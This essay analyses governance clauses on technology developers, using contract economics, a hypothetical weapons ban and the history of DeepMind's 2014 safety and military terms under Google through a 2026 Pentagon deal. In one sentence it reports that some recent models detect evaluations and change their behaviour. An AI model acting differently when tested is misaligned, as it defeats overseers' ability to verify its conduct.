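# Governance clauses on technology developers and whether they survive commercial pressure and changes of control

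## What governance clauses are and why they get renegotiated

A governance clause is a term, written or promised, that limits what a technology developer or its owner may do with the company or its technology. Investors and parent companies have accepted or insisted on such terms when buying into young companies that made drugs, chips, messaging software and artificial intelligence. The cases run from 1990, when the Swiss drug maker Roche bought control of the biotechnology company Genentech, to the arrangements at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in late 2026. In each case, the main questions are who could enforce the term, what was given up to keep it, and what happened to it when the company's finances or ownership changed.

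The people entitled to enforce a governance clause often agree to give up that right, usually in return for something, so the clause lapses without anyone breaking it. Economists have a fairly good explanation of why they agree.

### Who limits whom

Some clauses let an investor or parent company limit the developer. The simplest is the consent right, or veto, which lets the investor block decisions such as a sale of the company or a new issue of shares. Exclusivity obliges the developer to deal only with the investor in some line of business, as when OpenAI had to run its models on Microsoft's cloud. Under a funding condition, the developer receives or keeps money only if it meets a requirement by a certain date.

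Other clauses instead let founders limit the company that buys or funds them. Founders have asked for safety boards that can review or stop a project, and for bans on particular uses, such as the ban on military work that DeepMind's founders sought when they sold to Google. They have also asked for trigger clauses, which change the parties' rights when a stated event occurs. OpenAI's licence to Microsoft had one that excluded artificial general intelligence (AGI) from Microsoft's rights. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

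An investor with a veto is protecting its own money, and it still has its stake, its lawyers and a reason to read the accounts. A founder who won a ban on weapons work has usually sold her shares and may now work for the buyer, so to enforce the ban she might have to sue her employer over a harm that falls mostly on strangers. This difference alone suggests that investors' clauses will last longer than founders' clauses, or at least that investors will be paid more to give them up.

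### The parts of a clause

In a hypothetical case, a large company buys a small robotics laboratory and promises the founders that for ten years it will not sell the laboratory's work for use in weapons.

It matters which of the buyer's legal entities signed the promise. If a subsidiary signed and the parent later moves the robots and engineers into a different subsidiary, the founders have a valid claim against a company with little left in it. Careful drafters therefore bind the buyer's affiliates and successors too.

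The founders are the holder, the party with the right to enforce or waive the clause. A waiver is the holder's agreement not to enforce the clause, usually in return for something. Courts generally hear contract claims only from the parties or from people the parties clearly meant to benefit, so someone injured by one of the robots would have no claim under this clause, though she might have other claims.

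The consequences of breaching a governance clause depend on the remedy. Damages compensate the clause's holder only for its own loss, and founders whose robots are sold to an army may have no loss they can measure in money. An injunction, an order to stop, would help them more if a court granted it before the sale. A few contracts set a harsher consequence, such as the return of the technology to its inventors.

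The ten-year limit is a sunset, the date on which a clause ends by its own terms. The ban could also end early through a waiver, or through a change of control if nobody bound the new owner to it. A change of control is a sale, merger or reorganisation that puts different people in charge of a company.

Where the parties put a promise largely settles who can act on it.

| Where the promise sits | Who can usually enforce it | Who can release the company from it |
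|---|---|---|
| Sale or investment contract | The parties who signed | The same parties |
| Company charter | Shareholders and directors | Directors and shareholders, by amending the charter |
| Charter of a nonprofit | The state attorney general; directors | Directors, if the attorney general does not object |
| Undertaking (a promise given to a regulator or takeover authority as part of a deal) | The regulator | The regulator |
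| Press release or blog post | Usually nobody | The company alone |

Charter provisions have been disputed at OpenAI. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter from lawyers, nonprofit representatives and former employees opposing the company's plan to restructure, compares a nonprofit with a public benefit corporation, a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. An attorney general can enforce a nonprofit's purpose on the public's behalf. The signatories argued that in a public benefit corporation only shareholders can sue over the balance between purpose and profit, and that shareholders have strong financial reasons to favour profit.

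### Why contracts leave so much to later bargaining

Economists call a contract incomplete when it does not cover every future eventuality, and in practice all contracts are incomplete. *Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) gives the example of IBM and Microsoft in 1980, which could not have written a contract that provided for the rise of the internet because the future was too unclear. In another example, closer to the present subject, a biotechnology firm is pursuing one line of research toward a cure for diabetes when new research suggests that a different line might work better. If the contract doesn't cover this, somebody still has to decide whether to switch.

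A second difficulty, which Moore and Hart (1988) pointed out in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, is that the parties may be unable to describe an event in enough detail for a court to verify later that it happened. For example, the founders and the buyer might privately agree on whether software that plans an army's supply routes is a use "in weapons" and still be unable to prove it to a judge. In their model, the parties partly make up for this by including a procedure for revising the contract.

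Hart (2017) argues in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, that the owner decides whatever a contract leaves open. He calls this the residual control right and treats ownership as the possession of it. In his example, a power plant signs a long contract for coal from a mine next door, and the contract doesn't specify the ash content. Ten years later the mine can supply ashy coal within its rights and charge heavily for anything cleaner, because the plant has no good alternative supplier. Economists call this problem hold-up. If the plant's owner buys the mine, it can order the cleaner coal. An acquisition therefore transfers the right to make every decision that the contracts don't cover, and founders who sell keep control only over the decisions they explicitly reserved.

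Founders could try to keep more control, but they are often short of money. *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) models an entrepreneur with no wealth and a rich investor. The investor cares only about income, while the entrepreneur also cares about things such as her vision for the company. Suppose the investor has control, and a sale would bring him $50 million while destroying something worth $80 million to her. Even with $10 million in the bank, she could not pay him enough to forgo the sale. The sale goes through, and together they lose $30 million. If she has control instead, he may fear for his money and never invest.

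Aghion and Bolton's solution is to let control shift depending on events. In Hart's account of the model, the founder should have control when her private stake is large relative to the profits, and the investor should have control when the profits are large relative to her stake. This often means that the investor takes over when the company does badly. A later note, *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting: a comment*, proves that the main result on contingent control holds only under an additional condition. It is safer to use the model to explain why people write such terms than to show that the terms are always best.

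Venture capital contracts often make rights depend on later events. *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World* (Kaplan and Stromberg, 2003) examines the contracts for 213 investments that 14 venture capital firms made in 119 companies between 1986 and 1999. In about 73 per cent of the financing rounds, some right depended on a later event. In 18 per cent, a later event could shift voting control. In one round, for example, the investors took voting control if earnings before interest and tax fell below an agreed figure. Investors also agreed to give up power if the company did well. In 95 per cent of rounds, their special shares turned into ordinary ones when the company went public on good enough terms, typically at a share price at least three times what they had paid.

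The sample has limits. The researchers already had a relationship with all 14 firms, only five of the firms supplied an unselected set of deals, and 25 per cent of the companies had gone public by the end of 1999, compared with 16 per cent over the firms' whole history. The study covers what people signed and reveals little about what they later waived. Still, it shows investors tying control to things a court can check, such as earnings, net worth and the price at flotation. Founders who worry about misuse have no comparable number, so they use words like "safe", "military" or "AGI", whose meaning is open to bargaining.

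Timing makes matters worse, because the parties sign a clause when the event it guards against looks remote. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposes that AI firms promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. In its example, a firm earns $5 trillion in 2060 and owes about $488 billion a year from then on, in 2010 dollars. Assuming a 1 per cent chance of such success and a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the paper puts the expected cost at signing at about $649 million. (Discounting over the 41 years from 2019 gives closer to $1 billion.) A board could approve either amount fairly easily, but the board that receives the first bill would owe several hundred times as much. O'Keefe and colleagues worried that firms would by then look for loopholes or openly break the promise.

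### The price of a waiver

Four years after the sale of the robotics laboratory, an army offers contracts that would earn the new owner $5 billion, but the ban prevents the owner from accepting them. The founders would give up the ban for anything more than $1 billion. The public, which is not a party, values it at $20 billion.

If the owner pays the founders between $1 billion and $5 billion to give up the clause, both are better off than if they had kept it. At $3 billion, for example, each gains $2 billion, but everyone else loses $20 billion, so the world is $16 billion worse off. The deal breaks no contract, and the $20 billion loss doesn't affect the negotiation because neither side bears it.

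The same figures show why the waiver came when it did. In the year of the sale no army was interested, and the ban cost the owner perhaps $0.2 billion. The founders would not have waived it for a payment that size. The clause was secure while it cost the owner little, and it was renegotiated when the cost passed $1 billion. Better drafting would not have prevented the waiver.

In principle, the public could outbid the owner by paying the founders a little over $5 billion to protect something worth $20 billion to it. But spread over eight billion people, the loss is $2.50 each, and hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over that amount. Hart's lecture includes an example of harm to society, in which a private prison company saves money by hiring unqualified guards. In that case, though, the government is a party to the contract and can reopen it.

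One repair is to make breach more expensive. A $10 billion penalty would stop the owner from simply ignoring the ban, but it would not prevent a waiver if the founders would collect it, since they could sell the penalty along with the clause for the same $3 billion. To block the waiver, the owner must owe the penalty to a third party who will not waive it. Such terms are hard to obtain. English and American courts tend to refuse to enforce a contractual sum that is purely punitive, and Hart, discussing contracts that other economists had designed around a large fine payable to a third party, wrote that he knew of no real example.

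If the right belongs to someone who represents the public and counts the full $20 billion, that holder will turn down $5 billion. *Not for Private Gain* argues similarly that no sale price could compensate OpenAI's nonprofit for losing control over AGI. Hart signed it, and *OpenAI Alums, Nobel Laureates Urge Regulators to Save Company's Nonprofit Structure*, in the newsletter Obsolete, quotes him calling the proposed change "dangerous". This protection depends on the choice of representative. One whom the company appoints, or who would be glad to spend $3 billion on some other good cause, may value the clause at much nearer $1 billion than $20 billion.

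The parties can also leave the founders as holder and require a third party's consent to any waiver. The owner must then satisfy both. If the third party is a public official, she cannot lawfully take a share of the $3 billion, but she can bargain for safeguards, and sometimes should. Suppose she consents only to the sale of unarmed supply robots. The owner earns $4 billion, the founders lose something they valued at $1 billion, and the public loses $2 billion, for a net gain of $1 billion that an absolute ban would have prevented. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did something similar on a larger scale. They obtained 20 concessions, by the count in *Not for Private Gain*'s *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), before agreeing not to object to OpenAI's recapitalisation, which replaced its old ownership rights with new ones.

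### When breach pays

So far the owner has paid for its release. It could instead sell the robots and take the consequences. Breach fails to pay only when

probability of enforcement × penalty > gain from breach.

If breaking a clause would bring in $5 billion and there is an even chance of enforcement, the penalty has to exceed $10 billion to deter the breach, or $50 billion if the chance is one in ten.

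The probability of enforcement is the product of several chances. Suppose the founders have a 60 per cent chance of finding out, a 70 per cent chance of suing if they do, and a 60 per cent chance of winning if they sue. The probability of enforcement is then about 25 per cent, so the penalty must be about $20 billion, four times the gain. If judgment takes three years and the owner discounts at 10 per cent a year, the penalty must be about $26 billion.

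The chance of enforcement also limits what the owner will pay for a waiver. If the penalty is $12 billion and the chance of enforcement is 25 per cent, the owner expects a breach to cost it about $3 billion. It will not pay the founders more than that, even though the army contracts are worth $5 billion. If the chance drops to 5 per cent, it will offer at most $0.6 billion. The founders will probably accept, even though they think the ban is worth more.

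Hart describes the same pattern in a loan. A borrower owes $80 on assets that will earn $100 next year, and the lender could seize and sell them for only $60. The borrower can pay but threatens not to, and gets the debt reduced to about $60. On this view, a promise is worth about what the holder could recover by enforcing it.

### Where the arithmetic is too simple

The $20 billion is the most disputable number in the example. Many people would argue that the public benefits when a friendly army has better robots, and giving a public representative control of the clause means letting that person decide who is right. The other complications affect whether the owner keeps its word.

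Damage to a company's reputation can penalize it for breaking a promise, even without a court ruling. If a company that buys laboratories every year breaks a promise to one set of founders, the next set will ask for more money or sell to somebody else. If that costs the company $3 billion in later deals, the $3 billion is part of the penalty for the breach. The effect is slight for a buyer making its last big purchase. It is also much stronger against a breach than against a waiver, which both sides can announce as a friendly update to their agreement.

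Staff who may leave can matter more than either. Hart notes that buying a coal mine is worth little if only the present manager can run it, since she can hold out for more as an employee just as she could as the owner. In another of his examples, a manager borrows $100 for a project that will yield $120 but is worthless without her. Halfway through, she threatens to leave and bargains the debt down to $60. Suppose the robotics engineers would resign over weapons work, and replacing them would cost $6 billion. The owner would then keep a promise not to do that work, even if breaking it were worth $5 billion and no court could enforce it. Investors write contracts to weaken this power. In Kaplan and Stromberg's sample, about 70 per cent of rounds had non-compete terms for founders, and 41 per cent had vesting, under which a founder who leaves early forfeits shares or sells them back cheaply.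 Staff have more leverage in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, because the state does not enforce most non-competes against employees. Staff who own shares can also use their leverage against a clause that blocks a lucrative sale.

Acquisition agreements are usually confidential, which makes their governance clauses less likely to be enforced. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) borrows a definition of accountability with three requirements: outsiders can observe the conduct, a competent body can demand a justification, and that body can impose consequences. A secret clause fails the first requirement, because journalists, regulators and junior staff cannot complain about the breach of a term they have never read. Rost compared six arrangements for governing AI and rated the voluntary commitments of the leading laboratories weakest in institutional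 design, but acknowledges that the ratings are one analyst's. Clauses about AI safety are also hard to verify. Some recent models detect that they are being evaluated and change their behaviour, so even a safety board with full access may be unable to tell whether the developer has met its terms.

A commercial lawsuit can easily take three years, and by then the army has its robots and the engineers have moved on. Judges are reluctant to unwind a finished deal, and money is a poor substitute for a ban. Founders who want to keep the ban therefore need an injunction early in the case, when the evidence is thin, and they generally have to show that they would suffer harm that damages could not repair. Private arbitration is often quicker, but it is usually confidential, so the public may never learn of the dispute.

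## DeepMind's safety and military terms under Google

Google bought DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory in London, in January 2014, reportedly for about £400 million. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had started the company in 2010, and they sold it on two unusual conditions. A board would oversee the ethics and safety of DeepMind's work, and its technology would stay out of military and intelligence use. As far as outsiders know, the board had met only once by 2026. By then the US Department of Defense (which now calls itself the Department of War) had a contract to run Google's Gemini models, which DeepMind builds, on classified networks.

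Like the founders in the robotics example, DeepMind's three founders had sold their shares and now worked for the buyer. Their one advantage was that Google could not easily replace them.

### What Google agreed to in 2014

Neither Google nor DeepMind has published the acquisition agreement, so what outsiders know about it comes from people close to the sale. Hassabis is the source for the military term. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, Alex Turner, a safety researcher at the laboratory until June 2026, quotes him as saying that under the agreement "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". Taken literally, this would ban scheduling army trucks as well as aiming missiles, and it has no end date. It is unclear whether Hassabis was quoting the contract or summarising it from memory, and the difference could matter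 a lot in court.

In 2019 The Economist's magazine *1843* reported that DeepMind and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. 9to5Google's *DeepMind will control any artificial general intelligence it creates, not Alphabet/Google* relays the details, which came from one person familiar with the transaction. The agreement prevented Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind created. Nobody had disclosed who sat on the board, though all three founders were rumoured to be members.

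Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in DeepMind, has said that the promise of a board helped Google win the sale. According to ITPro's *Demis Hassabis*, Alan Eustace, a former senior vice-president at Google, similarly indicated that Hassabis accepted Google's offer on the understanding that DeepMind would take an ethical approach to AI, and turned down a larger offer from Facebook. If so, the founders accepted less money to get their terms. Eustace's account deserves the most weight, since a Google executive has little reason to exaggerate a promise that constrained Google. But he described a general understanding, which is much less definite than a contractual clause.

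None of these accounts covers which Google company made the promise, who could enforce or waive it, or what would follow a breach. Those points decide whether a clause lasts. If only the founders held the right to enforce the promise, they could have released Google from it privately at any time.

### One meeting at SpaceX

The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Hassabis for a 2026 biography, gives the fullest account of the next few years, though it leans towards DeepMind's side of events. The oversight board met only once, in August 2015, at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company.

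Conflicts of interest were probably part of the reason. In December 2015 Musk co-founded OpenAI, largely to counter Google's position in AI, and a laboratory cannot easily show its most sensitive plans to people who may be about to start a rival.

The board also had very little to do. Its reported power concerned AGI, which few people in 2015 expected soon, and no report mentions a routine duty such as approving projects. An investor's veto comes up whenever the company wants to issue shares or sell a division, so the investor gets used to exercising it and the company to asking for consent. A board that waits for AGI could go a decade without making a decision. People stop convening boards like that, which they can do without breaking a contract.

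The source for the *1843* report described the ethics board as having solid legal backing, but by then the founders had spent several years trying to get a different structure, which suggests they did not think the agreement was enough. Perhaps the agreement covered only AGI and they also wanted a say over everything that came before it, or perhaps they doubted that they could enforce a contract against their own employer.

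### Project Mario

In 2015 Google reorganised itself under a new parent company, Alphabet, which kept the more experimental ventures as separate companies. DeepMind's founders wanted DeepMind to be separate too, with more independence than the others had, and they opened talks under the code name Project Mario. They proposed a nine-member board, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents.

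On such a board, Alphabet and DeepMind would each have needed the votes of two of the three independents to win. That would have been a large concession for Google, which held all the shares and with them the residual control right. Under the proposal, it would have kept funding DeepMind while three outsiders held the deciding votes.

DeepMind and Google got as far as a term sheet in 2016. A term sheet summarises what the parties expect to put into a later contract and is usually not binding. Google backed out that November.

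AI had become much more valuable to Google in the meantime. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. In July DeepMind announced that its software could cut the energy used for cooling Google's data centres by up to 40 per cent. By then Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was describing the company's future as "AI-first". Granting DeepMind independence now meant giving up control of something central to Google's plans, a much larger concession than it would have been in 2014, when DeepMind was a small research group.

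The founders then sought $5 billion in outside pledges to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company", which would serve the world at large as well as its shareholders. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, offered $1 billion. The pledges would have let the founders tell Google that they had an alternative.

The threat was weak. DeepMind's accounts show a loss of about £470 million (roughly $600 million) for 2018. At that rate, Hoffman's money would have lasted less than two years and the full $5 billion about eight. Even these estimates are generous, because DeepMind's revenue came from other Alphabet companies, and an independent DeepMind would also have had to buy the computing power that Google supplied. The pledges also could not force a sale. Google owned the code, the patents and the name, so outside money could only have paid for the founders and their staff to leave and start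 again, and Google could have bid to keep each of them.

In 2017 DeepMind's independence talks with Google produced a draft agreement, but it came back covered in deletions and changes. The talks continued for four more years. Meanwhile, Google absorbed DeepMind's health unit, whose independent review panel closed. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google had ended the talks and that a board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

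DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and that year Alphabet wrote off about £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it. These losses left the founders with little bargaining power, but they don't fully explain Google's refusal. An owner who only wanted to stop losing money would have been glad to let Hoffman and others fund the laboratory. Google evidently thought DeepMind was worth the losses and, having covered them, had a reasonable argument for controlling what DeepMind produced.

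The founders probably had their best chance to secure control during the sale itself. In January 2014 a rival bidder was offering more money, and they could have made the nine-member board a condition of signing, though Google might have refused and bought another company. After the sale, they had no rival bidder and Google already had control, which it became less willing to give up with each success at DeepMind.

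### The weapons ban from 2018 to 2025

In 2018, while these talks were going on, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let its Maven contract lapse and published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue. Turner quotes the list as covering weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people" and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. In the same year DeepMind pledged not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Hassabis and Jeff Dean, later Google's chief scientist, signed the pledge personally.

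The 2018 principles were much narrower than the 2014 term. An AI system for army logistics would violate the ban Hassabis described but comply with the principles. Google announced at the time that it would keep working with the armed forces in other areas. The principles were also easier to drop, because Google had posted them on its own website and nobody else had a right to enforce them.

In April 2023 Google DeepMind (2023) announced that Google was merging DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, with Hassabis in charge of both. The merger made it harder to tell what the 2014 term covered. Before, one could say roughly which technology came out of DeepMind, but the merged unit built Gemini, which Google's cloud division sells to companies and governments. If the term covered Gemini, Google could not sell its main AI product to any army or intelligence service. Google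 probably never accepted that reading, and no report describes the founders insisting on it.

In May 2024 nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, around 5 per cent of the workforce, signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations. According to TechRadar's *Google DeepMind workers protest over US military and defense contracts*, they argued that supplying the Israeli military under a cloud contract called Project Nimbus broke Google's AI principles. They asked for a review of how military customers used DeepMind's technology and for a new governance body, but Google took no decisive action.

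On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of banned applications, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. He defended it in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025), saying "Our values and our intent has not changed", and offered to replace the ban with a test that the benefits must substantially outweigh the risks of harm.

The main difference between a ban and a balancing test is how easily others can show that a company has violated one. If Google had been building a targeting system in 2019, an employee who knew about it could have pointed to the list of banned uses to show that the company was breaking its word. Under the 2025 principles, she would have to show that Google had weighed benefits and harms wrongly, which would require information she probably wouldn't have.

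### The Pentagon contract of April 2026

Five months after the revision, in July 2025, the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents, many heavily redacted, which The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". Possible applications included logistics, intelligence and "warfighting". The documents include OpenAI's contract for classified networks, but by September 2026 the government had not released Google's.

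Public knowledge of Google's classified contract therefore depends on a leak. In mid-April 2026 Google and the Pentagon were still negotiating. *Google, DOW in Talks to Deploy Gemini AI in Classified Settings* (Host, 2026), citing other outlets, reported that Google had proposed wording to keep Gemini out of domestic surveillance, and out of autonomous weapons without a human in the loop, while allowing all other lawful uses. Around 27 April The Information reported that Google had signed. Reuters could not verify the report at first, but Google described the deal as an amendment to an existing contract. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported that on 1 May the Pentagon named Google among eight companies with agreements to put AI on classified networks.

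TradingPedia's *Google reportedly secures classified AI deal with Pentagon* (2026) repeats the deal's wording as quoted by The Information. The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". The parties agree that mass surveillance inside the United States and autonomous weapons are not intended uses, and that the models "should not be used for" either one "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google gets no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making", and it must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

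These terms seem to contain little or nothing that Google could enforce. "Should" normally expresses an expectation rather than an obligation, which would call for "shall" or "must", though the words "the parties agree" may give it a little more force. The phrase about human oversight makes the apparent ban conditional. On one reading, the condition applies to mass surveillance as well as to weapons, so surveillance with a responsible officer in charge would be acceptable. The quoted text does not define "appropriate". Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) sums up the result as a right for Google to recommend restrictions that the government need not follow.

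Even if Google had an enforceable right, it would have almost no chance of learning about a breach, because the models run on classified networks with no connection to the public internet and Google cannot see what officers ask them to do. A stricter ban would have had the same weakness unless it came with some form of inspection by people with security clearance.

Google has said that its military agreements include restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. According to Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military*, a spokesperson told the BBC in October 2026 that the company follows a consistent process for reviewing public sector contracts, including compliance with its acceptable use policies and AI principles. If the leak is accurate, the restrictions are in the text. But a review before signing can't do much about a contract that allows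 any lawful purpose, since the reviewers don't know what the purposes will be.

Even at the full $200 million, the contract would be worth less than a tenth of one per cent of Alphabet's annual revenue. Refusing it could have cost Google far more, because Google sells cloud services across the federal government and the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk two months earlier for refusing similar terms. Keeping a weapons ban therefore became much riskier commercially in February 2026, but Google had already dropped its only public commitment to one a year earlier.

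### Whether Google broke its promise

Turner spent the months before the contract trying to prevent it. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Junior staff looked at it, but the senior staff never replied. A few weeks later Google signed the contract without announcing it internally, and Turner found out from a Signal group chat at 11:45 p.m. He resigned and left on 9 June.

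He argues that Google broke the founding promise of 2014 and also appears to have broken the 2018 pledge. The 2025 revision removed the prohibitions, and under the 2026 contract Google gave up the ability to restrict particular uses. He especially criticizes Hassabis, who had announced the changes himself, for saying after the revision that nothing about the principles had changed.

He is right about 2014 if the words are given their ordinary meaning. Hassabis described a ban on any military or intelligence use of technology coming out of DeepMind, and Google now supplies the armed forces with models that DeepMind builds. The two conflict even without the leaked contract, because the prototypes of July 2025 were for explicitly military purposes, and a ban that wide applies whether or not a human approves each target.

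Google may not have breached a contract. The founders could have waived the term, it may have expired, or its definition of DeepMind's technology may have covered only the company as it stood before the 2023 merger. No founder has publicly accused Google of a breach, and Hassabis, who described the term, co-wrote the post that dropped Google's weapons ban. It therefore seems more likely that the term was waived, or that everyone quietly stopped applying it, than that Google openly breached it. If Hassabis did waive it, nobody has reported what he got in return, whereas the owner in the robotics example had to pay the founders for their consent.

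It is less clear whether the 2026 contract breaks the 2018 pledge, whose signatories promised not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The contract doesn't order such weapons, and IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* notes that the reporting does not establish that Google's models independently select targets. A signatory could argue that he is building a general model and that the customer is responsible for how it is used, but few people would have understood the pledge that way in 2018. People would normally expect someone who promises not to support a weapon to ask whether his product was going into one, and Google has agreed to contract terms that make this hard to find out.

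The weakest step in Turner's argument is his inference that Jeff Dean never threatened to resign. Turner reasons that a threat from somebody so valuable would have produced at least one binding provision. But the Pentagon had just shown with Anthropic that it would punish a company for insisting on limits, so Dean might have made the threat and failed. He could perhaps have persuaded Google not to sign at all. Dean left in August, and Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that he and several colleagues are starting a company in which Google will invest. Nothing public connects his departure with the Pentagon.

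### Hassabis's case for a seat at the table

Hassabis drew a different lesson from the failure of Project Mario. In remarks to his biographer that Turner quotes, he said he had first wanted to ensure safety "in a way that would be trustless", meaning without depending on anyone's goodwill. He later decided to focus on building trust with Google's leaders so that he could help decide safety questions when they came up. He thought a governance board would probably fail to do the right thing in a crisis.

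He has some evidence for this. DeepMind's own board met once. Google announced an outside council on AI ethics in 2019 and dissolved it within ten days, after employees objected to one of its members. Directors who meet a few times a year know less than the executives they oversee, and an owner who dislikes their decisions can usually find a way to replace them.

Hassabis has also had influence from the inside. bdnews24 (2025) reports, citing several people familiar with each episode, that he declined an offer from OpenAI around 2019 to form a joint venture, and that he gave low priority to an AI financial trading project, which reached exploratory talks with the asset manager BlackRock and later disbanded. Both ventures might have earned Alphabet money. Google has also sometimes turned down military work. It stopped bidding for a Pentagon drone contract, apparently after an internal ethics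 review.

The OpenAI and BlackRock decisions, though, were about what DeepMind would work on, and the head of a laboratory normally has a large say in that. The military term was about which customers Google could sell to. Google Cloud makes those sales, and its head reports to Pichai, so a position at DeepMind may have been the wrong one for protecting that term.

The DeepMind case also gives only limited support to the claim that boards fail under pressure, because the ethics board was never tested and the nine-member board never existed. The attempt to get Google to create a board with power failed, which suggests that owners will not grant such boards once the technology is valuable. That failure is little evidence of how three independent directors would have voted on a Pentagon contract in April 2026. They might have approved it under the same government pressure that Hassabis faced,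 but he was also an executive with a salary, shares and a chief executive to answer to.

Outsiders cannot check whether the seat worked. Hassabis may have opposed the contract and lost, obtained the sentence about human oversight, or agreed with the whole deal. Turner concedes that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse. A board could leave minutes, and a director could resign and explain why. The 25-page proposal relied more on this kind of visibility than on anyone's courage. It would have created a seven-person review body, with two members from Google Cloud, to advise on contracts without a veto. If management overruled the body, a yearly report to AI staff would have disclosed it, and management could not have dissolved the body without advance notice.

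Hassabis does favour formal checks on the models themselves. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* discusses an essay in which he envisages regularly updated technical evaluations, with developers fixing vulnerabilities before and after release. Such evaluations could show whether a model is reliable enough for a given task, but not whether an army should have it.

The largest problem with relying on someone's position for protection is that others can remove them from it. On 5 August 2026 Google announced that Hassabis would step down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and become its chairman. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, reports that Pichai did not appoint a new chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, the laboratory's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice-president in California, reporting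 to Pichai. One engineer told Nolan that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. A Google spokesperson disputed that power was shifting to California and said Hassabis's new role was an expanded one, focused on science and long-term strategy. Hassabis may well keep his influence with Pichai, but the protection now depends on their relationship, and Hassabis no longer runs the laboratory. The next chairman may not care at all about the promises of 2014.

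### Staff as the remaining check

No outside party can enforce the military terms, so resistance has come mainly from DeepMind's employees. In the days around the signing in April, some 600 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reject classified work, and more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents signed openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The signatories argued that refusing all classified work was the only way to guarantee that Google did not become associated with harmful uses. That rule is blunter than the 2018 principles and would exclude plenty of harmless work. However, Google can check its own compliance with that rule, but not with a ban on particular uses inside a network it cannot see.

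The letter did not change the contract. A staff revolt in 2018 had ended Google's part in Project Maven, so employees' leverage seems to have fallen. Rivals such as OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to supply the Pentagon, which made a refusal look less effective, and the government had shown that it would retaliate. Few employees have resigned so far. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, and Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words", both left in October 2026. Several of the laboratory's best-known researchers also left during the year, but Nolan's sources attributed those exits mostly to rival offers, the hope of getting rich from shares in companies about to go public, and frustration at falling behind. Google spent heavily on bonuses to keep people. Losing staff for those reasons hurts Google just as much, but doesn't give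 it a reason to change its military contracts.

In May 2026 DeepMind employees in London took a more formal step through two unions, Unite and the Communication Workers Union, which asked Google to recognise them for about 1,000 staff connected with the London office (Fortune, 2026). Nolan traces the campaign back to the removal of the weapons ban in February 2025. Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, the British conciliation service. The two sides have disagreed about which employees the unions would represent. If Google agreed to put limits on military work into a collective agreement, the unions would become a holder of those limits, with members inside the company and some reason to watch for compliance. They probably cannot force Google to agree, because British law requires an employer to bargain only over pay, hours and holidays when a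 union wins recognition through the statutory procedure.

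## WhatsApp's vesting clause under Facebook

As far as outsiders know, Google faced no financial penalty for breaking its promises to DeepMind's founders. In February 2014, a month after that sale, Jan Koum and Brian Acton agreed to sell their messaging app, WhatsApp, to Facebook. Both men disliked advertising. Under their contract, if Facebook added money-making features to WhatsApp without their consent, they could reportedly leave and immediately collect Facebook shares they would otherwise have earned only by staying for years.

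Under such a clause, Facebook was free to add advertisements whenever it thought they were worth the cost of early vesting. Unlike with a ban, the founders need no injunction and don't have to prove that the advertisements caused them any loss, which Koum and Acton could hardly have done. Early vesting probably also avoids the courts' objection to punitive sums, because Facebook had already promised the founders these shares as pay.

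### The sale

Koum and Acton came to dislike Yahoo's display ads while working there together. At WhatsApp their motto was "no ads, no games, no gimmicks", and they charged users 99 cents a year. According to *Negotiation in the news*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, first asked to buy the company in 2012. Koum turned him down because of Facebook's advertising model.

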